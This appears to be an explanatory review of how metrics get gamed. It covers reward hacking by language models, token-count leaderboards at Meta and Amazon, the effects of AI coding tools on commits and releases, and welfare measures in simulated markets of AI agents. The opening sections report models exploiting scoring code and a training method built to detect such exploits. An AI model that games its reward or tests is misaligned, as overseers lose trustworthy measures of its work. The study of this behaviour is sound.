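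*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains two models against each other. The first, a language model, learns to write answers that get high scores from a reward model, which rates answers automatically. The second tries to detect answers that exploit the ratings, and the first gets a lower reward when the second detects one. Another penalty keeps the answers close to ordinary text, because the designers would learn little about subtler flaws from a search that found only high-scoring gibberish.

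Training can also make a model more likely to exploit a metric. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language models that can run code and edit files, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which is V3 with further reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls the comparison strong evidence that this kind of training is associated with more reward hacking, while the survey calls it suggestive. The survey's description seems right, because the comparison involves only one pair of models.

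### When a search finds no exploit

Rare exploits are easy to miss. If a model exploits a metric in 0.6% of independent runs, a team that runs it 100 times has a 55% chance of seeing no exploit. The team would need about 500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The result would still apply only to that model, and R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times as high as V3's.

Extra runs don't help if the optimiser is too weak. A team that tested the merging task only with small networks could run thousands of simulations and see the controlled car join the highway every time. Because Pan and colleagues found sudden shifts, even a steady improvement in both rewards is weak evidence about what a larger network will do.

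A search also can't find harm that the simulator leaves out. Gilbert and colleagues mention that routing algorithms help cause congestion on suburban roads in Los Gatos, California, by recommending a short cut that can't handle so many drivers. A simulation of one ramp and one highway has no suburban roads, so its average journey time could improve while journeys elsewhere got longer.

A report of an unsuccessful search should therefore describe how hard the team looked. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends stating how many independent runs the team did, whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code, and how the team decided what counted as an exploit. If the search found an exploit, the report should state whether the behaviour continued after the team closed the loophole. For the merging task, it would also help to list the network sizes and training times, so that a team with a larger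 network would know it had to search again.

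## AI coding tools: more code, fewer extra releases and no more use

In 2026, staff at some technology companies competed on leaderboards to use the most tokens, the units of text, about four characters long, that a language model reads or writes. Observers called the habit "tokenmaxxing". Employees found the flaw in the leaderboards themselves, without anyone having to train an optimiser to find it.

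### Ranking employees by tokens

*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that tracked token use by more than 85,000 Meta staff. It listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days staff used over 60 trillion tokens. The top user alone used 281 billion, worth about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. That averages roughly 108,000 tokens a second, so software agents must have used nearly all of them. Some employees left agents working for hours to raise their counts.

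Amazon had an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, the company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and some staff used an in-house agent-building tool to automate unnecessary tasks. Amazon told employees that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but the counts still worked as a target. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several employees suspected managers watched the counts anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

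Both leaderboards had closed by the end of May. Meta's went down two days after a press report, with a notice saying that people had shared its data outside the company. Amazon said Kirorank had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees suspected it closed because of cheating and cost. HR Brew reports that a senior vice president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

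The evidence of gaming comes mostly from anonymous employees, and nobody has published a count of the tokens wasted. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* estimated that Meta's tokens cost $900 million at list price, or perhaps $100 million or more after discounts, and attributed much of the bill to tokenmaxxing. That estimate doesn't separate useful tokens from useless ones.

One Meta engineer suspected that the leaderboard's real aim was to get people using AI. If so, it may have worked, but tokens were a poor measure of adoption, because the top user used as many as 400 average employees combined. Amazon's 80% target avoids this problem by counting each developer once, although a developer would count even with one pointless prompt a week.

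*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced revised guidance in October 2026 that put outcomes ahead of tools. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Terkowitz calling counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. He also wrote that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Both can be true, just as average speed tracked commute time until a program started maximising it. He advised managers to ask the lightest users why they use AI so little, and to check whether the heaviest users' output rises with their usage. That check requires a measure of output, and many of the easy ones just count code.

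### From lines of code to releases

Software passes through several stages before anyone uses it. A developer writes lines of code in files and groups related changes into a "commit". A "pull request" proposes adding commits to a project, and other developers can review it before somebody merges it. Each project is stored in a "repository". A "release" is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

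Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much AI tools increased activity at each stage. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared three generations of tools:

- autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types;
- "sync" agents, which write and edit code while the developer supervises;
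- "async" agents, which take a task away and come back with a pull request.

They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been active on the same date a year earlier, and followed both through the same weeks of their years. Developers from the same year would have been a worse baseline because many were probably using AI privately. They then divided each developer's activity by that person's average from before adoption.

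The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the three generations together.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All three, as a multiple of earlier activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | 2.5 |
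| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | 1.3 |

A company that judged these tools by lines of code would see a seventeenfold gain, but releases rose by less than a third. Async agents add nothing to the last row because they can't publish a release themselves.

The rise from 1 to 17.3 combines estimates from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025, so it doesn't describe the change for any one developer in the study. It also depends on the choice to add the gains. If agents raised output that autocomplete had already increased, multiplying would make more sense. Commits would then reach 3.3 times their earlier level instead of 2.8, and releases would still be at 1.3.

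The figures are averages of individual percentage changes, which can differ a lot from growth in the total. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by 11%. With sync agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. Weighting each group by its earlier activity gives a rise of about 70% in total commits, well below the 109% in the table.

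The release figures are the least certain. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, so the figures leave out anyone whom AI helped to publish a first release. Only about one in six of those who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had published in that period. The gain for sync agents was 20% overall, but 29% for Claude Code and almost none for two other tools. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. If a team publishes once a month and starts putting twice as many features into each version, its count stays the same.

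### Why the gains might shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of bottlenecks. At each stage, people have to combine the previous stage's output with their own effort, such as checking, testing and deciding what to include. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, the extra code has to wait for people who work no faster than before.

How badly the extra code piles up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, just as a second van is useless without a second driver. At one or above, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which means extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort.

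With their estimates, the gain at each stage follows from the gain at the stage before:

next gain = (0.75 × previous gain⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Gains are written as multiples, so a 228% increase is 3.28. The 0.75 is roughly the weight on material from the previous stage, and the 0.25 is the weight on new human effort. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The middle column below repeats the calculation with the 3.28 for autocomplete. The last column shows what would happen if AI could write unlimited code but nothing else changed.

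| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Model | Model with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Repositories | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

If the model is right, autocomplete had already produced almost all the extra releases that faster typing alone could bring, so further gains would have to come from help at later stages. The model predicts that a tool that only writes code would raise commits by 32%. Sync agents raised them by 109%, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that agents help with later stages too.

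The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has two adjustable numbers and has to match only five. Those five fall fairly steadily, so many other formulas would fit about as well. Part of the drop could also come from coding agents' tendency to write long-winded code, which raises the line count without adding anything useful. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may inflate lines and files but argue that it can't explain the drop from commits to releases. They also call the model highly stylised and don't claim to have identified how software production works. So 0.25 describes how quickly the gains shrink, but somebody would have to observe the people doing the checking to confirm that they are the reason.

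### Testing the method on tools without AI

People often pick up a new tool just as they start a busy period, so their activity might have risen anyway. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools that don't use AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so it runs the same way on different machines).

Commits jumped after people adopted GitHub Pro or Docker, then fell back. By weeks 21 to 30 they were 14% higher for GitHub Pro, which Demirer and colleagues treat as no effect, and 23% higher for Docker, which may make people more productive. The 109% increase for sync agents is far larger than either. The 36% increase for autocomplete is closer to them, but earlier field experiments found a gain of roughly 26%, so the true effect is probably positive and somewhat smaller than 36%.

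The study leaves out private GitHub repositories, and therefore most of the software that companies write for their own use. A bank might gain a great deal from using agents to automate its accounts without publishing a release, and these tests would be unlikely to detect that gain. Demirer and colleagues also couldn't measure quality directly and could judge it only by how many people downloaded or rated an app.

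The developers in the study had all adopted their tools by the end of 2025, so the results don't cover the stronger agents of 2026. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits grew sharply after a new model came out in November 2025.

### More apps, and no more use of them

People benefit from software only if they use it, so a release is still not the intended good. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at app stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google's Play Store had been shrinking for years, but new apps there recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

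For each month's new apps in the first three stores, the researchers added up use in the three months after launch, counting downloads for Android and Chrome and ratings for Apple, which doesn't reveal downloads. The totals for Apple and Android were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. Chrome's fell, but it had been falling before agents arrived. These totals cover only new apps in their first three months, so they would leave out any benefit from developers using AI to improve existing apps.

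More apps may have brought no more use for two main reasons. The extra apps may be worth little, because AI makes it easy to publish something that barely works, while testing it, polishing it and finding out what people want are still slow. Or the apps may be as good as earlier ones but harder to find, because search rankings and recommendations have room for only so many. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

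They do argue that the new apps didn't give people anything better suited to their tastes, because a growing share found almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. But the number of successful apps can rise even when that share rises. At the start of 2025, 21% of at most 50,000 new apps a month reached 10 ratings, which is no more than 10,500. If 14% of the 100,000 apps launched in April 2026 do the same, 14,000 will reach that level. So more new apps may be finding a small audience than before, and some of their users may have switched from something that suited them less well.

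That benefit would barely show up in total use, because people have limited time for apps. A switch from one budgeting app to a better one mostly moves use from the first to the second, like the extra sessions Bing takes from a competitor.

The low-value explanation still seems somewhat more likely for most of the extra apps. The difficulty of finding users for a new app wouldn't by itself explain why developers who were already publishing produced so much more code but only slightly more releases. Something after the code is written seems to hold them back, and it could easily affect quality too. This evidence is indirect, though, and three months is a short time for an unknown app to catch on.

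An app store could settle the question by showing randomly chosen users a random selection of apps from 2024 and 2026, all equally prominently, and recording how many people still use each app a month later. If people keep the newer apps as often as the older ones, the problem is that users aren't finding the newer apps, but if they delete more of them, the newer apps are worse. It would be easier to follow the apps launched in 2025 for another year or two, but users might still not find good apps that were ranked too low.

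### A company that ordered twice as many pull requests

A study of one company can examine code review more closely than a study of all of GitHub. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company's official measure of productivity was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

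The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more.

Because developers chose when to start using AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with the change in the same month among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. From this comparison, they estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, perhaps because of better models or automated review, or for reasons unrelated to AI. AI could therefore have raised output to anywhere from 1.5 to 2.09 times its earlier level.

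A public target gives engineers an obvious way to cheat, which is to split one piece of work into several pull requests. He and colleagues looked for this and for other signs that the extra output wasn't real:

| Possible problem | What they found |
|---|---|
| Splitting work into smaller pieces | The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines |
| Padding the count with routine changes | New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall |
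| Working longer hours | Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain |
| Merging more faulty code | The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly |

The size check is the least convincing. If AI writes longer code for the same task, an engineer could split a job in two and still submit larger pull requests than before. The number of files in each pull request stayed the same, which is some evidence against splitting, since splitting would usually reduce it. The timing is better evidence, because engineers gaming the target would probably have started soon after the announcement, whether or not they used AI.

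The metric had passed a baseline comparison, a search for gaming and a rough check on quality. But it counted only what authors produced, not the work of reviewing it. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

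The number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold, much more than the percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. There are now 310, and 32% of them, or about 99, have none.

The share of pull requests that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many others without comment.

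The metric also left out the money spent on AI tools. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, or from less than $2 to about $19 per pull request. Some of the increase came from developers switching from another tool, Cursor, whose cost the researchers couldn't measure in dollars. But $19 is little compared with a few hours of an engineer's pay, so the reviewers' time probably matters more for this company.

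### Whether less human review did any harm

The extra work for reviewers is a drawback, but it is less clear that the code got worse. Human reviewers miss faults, and automated ones may catch many of them. If the automated reviews are good enough, the company has saved its engineers some tedious work.

The main evidence that quality held up is the revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones. Nobody earned anything from it, so it is a held-out measure, but it counts only faults that somebody notices and fixes by removing the change. Repairing a fault with a new pull request leaves the rate unchanged. He and colleagues also checked for such repairs, and found that engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. That comparison is loose because they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code.

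Other harms would take longer to show up. Review also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works, and a team that stops reviewing code may struggle when something breaks a year later. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and say their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

They recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Those targets could go wrong in the same way. A reviewer who needs to show more comments can write "looks good" on every pull request, and many of the company's approvals may already have involved little reading. A more reliable check would be to plant known faults in a small random sample of changes, record how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before they reach customers. This would be a positive control for the review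 process and would test human and automated reviewers on the same faults.

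## Simulated markets of AI agents: when a welfare gain is not what it seems

App stores record how many people download an app, but not how much they value it. In a simulated market, researchers decide what each buyer values and what each seller's costs are, so they can calculate how much good each trade does and add up the total. Language models then play the buyers and sellers. Researchers can use these simulations to test rules for online marketplaces cheaply before real AI agents start shopping for people, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion about a rule from an exact total.

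### Adding up the gains from trade

The market in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) has 11 buyers and 11 sellers of a single good. Each buyer has a private maximum price, and each seller has a private minimum. Both range from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. If the buyer with the $3.25 maximum buys from the seller with the $0.75 minimum, the trade creates a surplus of $2.50, whatever price they agree on. Total surplus is the sum of the surpluses from all trades.

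The highest possible total surplus is $7.50, from six trades. More trades can produce less surplus. If ten buyers each bought from a seller whose minimum was 25 cents below the buyer's maximum, the ten trades would produce a total surplus of only $2.50.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a more realistic market at Microsoft. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a plate of flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searches for restaurants, asks them about prices and amenities, and pays for one of the orders they propose. The customer's utility is

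utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal's average price is $10, a customer gains $11 by getting it for $9 and loses $9 by paying that much for the wrong meal. The main result, consumer welfare, is the sum of these utilities over all completed transactions.

When assistants wrote their own search queries, the leading commercial models of 2025 did better than a shopper who knew the menus and prices but not the amenities. When the market showed each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare. But increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut consumer welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Assistants also chose the first proposal that arrived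 between 60% and 100% of the time.

Consumer welfare leaves out the sellers. The simulated businesses have prices but no costs, so nobody can calculate their profits. If an assistant pays $12 for a suitable meal it could have bought for $10, consumer welfare falls by $2, but a restaurant receives the money. If it buys the wrong meal, a need worth $20 goes unmet. The 65.4% fall combines both kinds of loss, so it doesn't show how much value disappeared and how much moved to the restaurants.

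### Why a lower price is only a transfer

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, counted both sides of the market. Their agents negotiate hotel bookings, and each simulated buyer has assigned values for features such as breakfast, a quiet room or late checkout. For a completed booking,

buyer surplus = V − p − o

seller profit = p − C

welfare = V − C − o

V is what the booking is worth to the buyer, p is the price, C is the hotel's cost, and o is the value of the buyer's outside option, the best alternative to booking. All three measures are zero if the buyer doesn't book. The price cancels in the last line because the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

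Suppose a guest values a room at $200, the hotel spends $120 to provide it, and the guest's outside option is worth $20. Breakfast is worth $8 to the guest and costs the hotel $12.

| Offer | Buyer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for $190 (guest refuses) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room for $170 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Room for $150 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Room and breakfast for $176 | 12 | 44 | 56 |

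Cutting the price from $170 to $150 triples the guest's surplus but doesn't change welfare. Cutting it from $190 to $170 raises welfare by $60, because the guest would have refused the room at $190. If the guest books the room with breakfast for $176, they do slightly better than with the room alone for $170, but welfare is lower because breakfast costs more to provide than it is worth to the guest. So a marketplace rule can raise welfare only by changing which bookings happen or what they include.

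Total welfare can also hide how consumers fare. In one market in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), welfare is always 260 per period and the price only determines how firms and consumers divide it, so firms could take nearly all of it without changing the total. In a second market, where high prices also reduce sales, a change in the set-up cut the welfare loss from 12.9% to 0.8% of the competitive level, while consumer surplus nearly doubled, from 33.7 to 66.1. Total welfare alone would not have shown most of that gain to consumers.

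### Two marketplace rules and a large apparent gain

Zhu and Chang tested two rules that a booking platform might impose. An information rule stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget, urgency or alternatives. A conduct rule stopped sellers from forcing optional extras into the basic package. The same model played buyer and seller. The models tested were the 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model family.

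In their first version, the two rules together raised average welfare at every size, but they also changed how agents made and chose offers. Without the rules, the seller proposed a single package, and the buyer had to accept or refuse all of it. With the rules, the seller listed a basic room and separate extras, and a program picked the best combination for the buyer. So some of the gain could have come from the better menu and the help with choosing.

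Zhu and Chang ran the test again with the same offer format and the same choice procedure in every condition.

| Model size | Gain in first version | Gain in controlled version | 95% interval, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

At the smallest size, 92% of the gain disappeared, and at the middle size it became a loss. The unguarded market was a bad baseline because it differed from the guarded one in more than the rules. Zhu and Chang don't conclude that the rules do harm at the middle size, since the sign of the effect varies between models and each of the 30 buyers had only one conversation per condition.

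### Where the remaining 23.8 came from

With the largest model, the share of buyers who completed a booking rose from 0.77 to 0.90, and welfare per completed booking rose from 137.5 to 143.6. The quantity and quality split gives

more bookings: 137.5 × 0.133 = 18.3

better bookings: 0.90 × 6.1 = 5.5

About 77% of the gain came from completing more bookings. With 30 buyers, that was a rise from 23 bookings to 27.

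More bookings are a real benefit if the simulation values the buyers' outside options correctly. Of the full set of 60 buyers, 43 had an outside option worth less than zero. Suppose a buyer's outside option is worth −30, perhaps because the only other hotel is bad and expensive. The simulation then adds 30 to the welfare from a booking. If that buyer could have stayed at home and lost nothing, the extra 30 isn't a real gain. Estimating what would have happened otherwise matters as much here as it did for carbon credits.

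The gain was also odd because each rule on its own slightly lowered welfare with the largest model (one by 3.5 and the other by 8.4), but together they raised it by 23.8. The rules might reinforce each other, but nothing similar happened at the other two model sizes.

The four largest gains among the buyers totaled 916 units, while the net gain for all 30 buyers was about 714. The other 26 buyers therefore lost about 8 units each on average.

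### Running the same conversations again

Zhu and Chang ran six new conversations for each of those four buyers, three with the rules and three without. The average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Two of the four buyers still gained, one lost 68.3, and one showed no change.

Some of this fall was predictable, because picking the buyers with the largest gains also picks the luckiest conversations, just as English councils enrolled families during their worst spells. The fall shows how little we can learn from a single conversation, but it doesn't show that the rules have no effect. About half of the variation in the repeated test came from differences between conversations with the same buyer under the same rules, even though the researchers had set the models to produce fairly predictable text.

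The repeated test was also too small to settle the question. Its significance test compares the result with all 16 ways of assigning plus or minus signs to the four buyers' effects, so its two-sided p-value could not be lower than 2/16, or 0.125. The actual p-value was 0.50. If effects vary as much among other buyers as they did among these four, a study would need about 115 buyers, with three conversations per condition, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 23.8.

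### A seller told to pursue profit earned less

Rules against exploitation can only be tested on sellers that try to exploit buyers, so Zhu and Chang checked whether telling the largest model to put more weight on profit made it earn more.

| Instruction to the seller | Average profit | Questions probing what the buyer could pay, per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the platform | 25.8 | 0.17 |
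| Act in your own interest | 57.5 | 0.17 |
| Stronger pressure for profit | 33.8 | 0.83 |

Under the strongest instruction, the seller acted more greedily, asking about five times as many probing questions, but earned about 40% less than under the standard instruction. The check covered only three buyers and 18 conversations, so the three instructions might have ranked in the expected order with a different sample. Still, calling a model "self-interested" in its instructions doesn't establish that it maximises profit.

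### Two scripted sellers as positive controls

Zhu and Chang tested whether their measures could detect a useful rule by replacing the language model with two simple programs. One looked through the possible offers and chose the most profitable. The other forced into the package up to two extras that were worth less to the buyer than they cost to provide. The conduct rule should raise welfare in the second case because it prevents this waste.

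The table shows average results over 60 buyers. The levels follow from the changes that Zhu and Chang report.

| | Profit-maximising seller, no rules | Wasteful seller, no rules | Either seller, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer surplus | 0 | 0 | 44.0 |
| Seller profit | 169.1 | 125.9 | 100.6 |
| Welfare | 169.1 | 125.9 | 144.6 |

Buyers gain 44.0 in both cases, but the rules lower welfare by 24.5 with the profit-maximising seller and raise it by 18.7 with the wasteful one. A platform that reported only buyer surplus would count the two cases as equally successful.

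The profit-maximising seller captures all of the buyers' surplus and still produces the highest possible total welfare. It knows what each buyer will pay, so it includes every extra the buyer values above its cost and charges the full value, which economists call perfect price discrimination. The rules interfere with this, presumably because a seller that knows less sometimes asks too much and loses a worthwhile sale. A platform might accept that loss to help buyers, but it should then defend the rules as fairer, since they don't create value.

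The controls show that the welfare measure works, just as the deliberately bad search results showed that Bing's metrics worked. But the effect of the rules depends on which program real sellers resemble, which the controls don't show.

### Four conditions, and two ways to withhold a conclusion

Zhu and Chang turned their experience into four conditions that a study should meet before it claims that a rule affects welfare.

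| Condition | What it requires | Verdict on their own study |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Sellers respond to the goal they have been given | Inconclusive |
| Protocol | Only the rules differ between conditions | First version invalid, controlled version passes |
| Stability | The effect is larger than the variation between repeated conversations | Inconclusive |
| Accounting | The study reports completed trades, buyer surplus, seller profit and welfare together | Passes |

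"Invalid" means that a known flaw rules out the interpretation, as the different offer formats did. "Inconclusive" means that the question makes sense but the evidence is too weak to answer it. Neither means "no effect". Passing one condition doesn't make up for failing another. The overall verdict is that the study supports no claim about whether the rules work.

That is a sensible reading of their evidence, though the study is narrow. All the models came from one family, and even the largest is far weaker than the leading agents of 2026, which might follow a profit instruction better. Having one model play both sides may have made the negotiations friendlier than they would be between two different models. Sellers had only two rounds of questions, so they had little chance to exploit personal information, and the information rule had little to prevent. Hotel bookings were the only product,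 and although the four conditions would apply to other markets, the numbers might differ.

### A gain shared by both sides

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a gain that can't be just a transfer between buyers and sellers. Sellers in their simulated shop could advertise a low-quality product as a high-quality one. An honest sale of a high-quality product gave each side $4, while passing off a low-quality one gave the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4. The researchers compared a market that relied on customer ratings with one where sellers could also put up a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved they had lied.

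| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Seller profit | 1,234.0 | 1,625.4 |
| Buyer utility | 776.0 | 1,485.4 |
| Sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Dishonest sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |

Combined payoffs rose by 1,100.8. About 589 of that came from extra sales, valued at the old average payoff, and about 512 from a higher payoff per sale. Buyers in the simulation bought everything on offer in both markets, so sales grew only because sellers listed more. This counts against Lei and colleagues' suggestion that buyers responded to the deposits as a sign of credibility.

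The sellers were not maximising profit either. With ratings alone, a seller could have made $54 a round by lying about every product, but the average was about $12. By Zhu and Chang's first condition, the result describes how GPT-4o behaves as a seller, and a seller more intent on profit might respond differently.

A metric can also look good only because sellers haven't reacted to it. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulated two firms selling subscriptions with complicated fees. An AI buyer with a calculator chose the best offer 84% of the time, versus 69% for one that saw a verified total price for each offer. Consumers were also better off with the calculator when every combination of prices and fee descriptions was equally common.

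Ning then worked out which combinations profit-seeking firms would choose, given each buyer's mistakes. In the worst stable outcome for consumers, their surplus was 53.1 with verified totals and 32.9 with the calculator, so the ranking reversed. How often a buyer makes mistakes matters less than whether it makes them at prices that are profitable for sellers. The reversal is uncertain, because recalculating the firms' choices on resampled data gave differences in surplus from −13.3 to 33.8. Ning also calculated the firms' choices and didn't observe any seller learning to exploit the buyer.

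### When the total hides who gained

Adding up surplus treats a dollar as equally good whoever receives it. Many studies of groups of AI agents treat rewards the same way. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, measures social welfare as the total reward of all players over all rounds. Other studies add a measure of equality. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) simulates where people choose to live and reports how evenly they spread out, because a high total could hide nearly empty neighbourhoods.

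The choice of measure can change which agents look best. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained agents to care about one another in games where selfish play hurts the group. Some agents could see the others' rewards, while the rest had to estimate them. In one game, Clean Up, agents collect apples that grow only while somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In another, Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten. The paper evaluated the results by total reward and by Nash welfare, which multiplies the agents' rewards instead of adding them, so it falls towards zero if any agent gets almost nothing.

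In Commons Harvest, the agents that could see rewards earned the highest total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent, so welfare was no higher. Across the games, Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive configurations often left one agent with almost nothing. High output and equality don't always conflict, though. In Clean Up, agents that disliked inequality produced more when they had to estimate rewards than when they could see them, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In an earlier study of the same kind of game, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), agents with both altruistic and fairness preferences earned more in total and shared it more equally than the comparison agents.

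Sustainability matters when agents share something they can use up, such as a forest. Total payoff partly captures this, because a depleted forest yields nothing in later rounds, but it misses damage done just before the game ends. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore combines total gain with equality, overuse and two measures of how long the resource lasts, and gives three-quarters of the weight to overuse and survival. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) separately reports survival, total payoff, efficiency and the share that a powerful leader takes. Its measures worsened by 29% to 87% on average when some agents had power over others, so the total alone would have led to the same broad conclusion there.

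Adding a measure to a score may not affect the result. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, scored simulated societies on productivity, survival and conflict. But their simulation removed four of the six agents on a fixed schedule, so survival could not exceed a third. It was a third under three of the four sets of rules tested. The best set scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for rules asking agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. Neither society had any conflict, so the whole 0.307 gap came from productivity.

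*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the definition of welfare mattered. In each of its 1,535 scenarios, two AI agents each choose between two actions, such as limiting or accelerating autonomous weapons. The total payoff, the payoff of the worse-off player and Nash welfare gave the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios. They differed only in games of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down.

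Suppose two players in a game of Chicken each get 4 if both back down. If only one backs down, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. The total is 8 either way, but the lowest payoff falls from 4 to 0. The totals in Chicken scenarios were often this close. When Cobben and colleagues changed the sizes of the payoffs but kept their order, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of Chicken trials. The ranking of AI models hardly changed, though, with no model moving more than two places.

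This agreement probably wouldn't carry over to Clean Up. Cobben and colleagues chose games that give both players the same options and payoffs, and in most of them both players do equally well in the best outcome. In Clean Up, some agent has to leave the apples to clean the river, so a high total can depend on one agent working for the others without reward.
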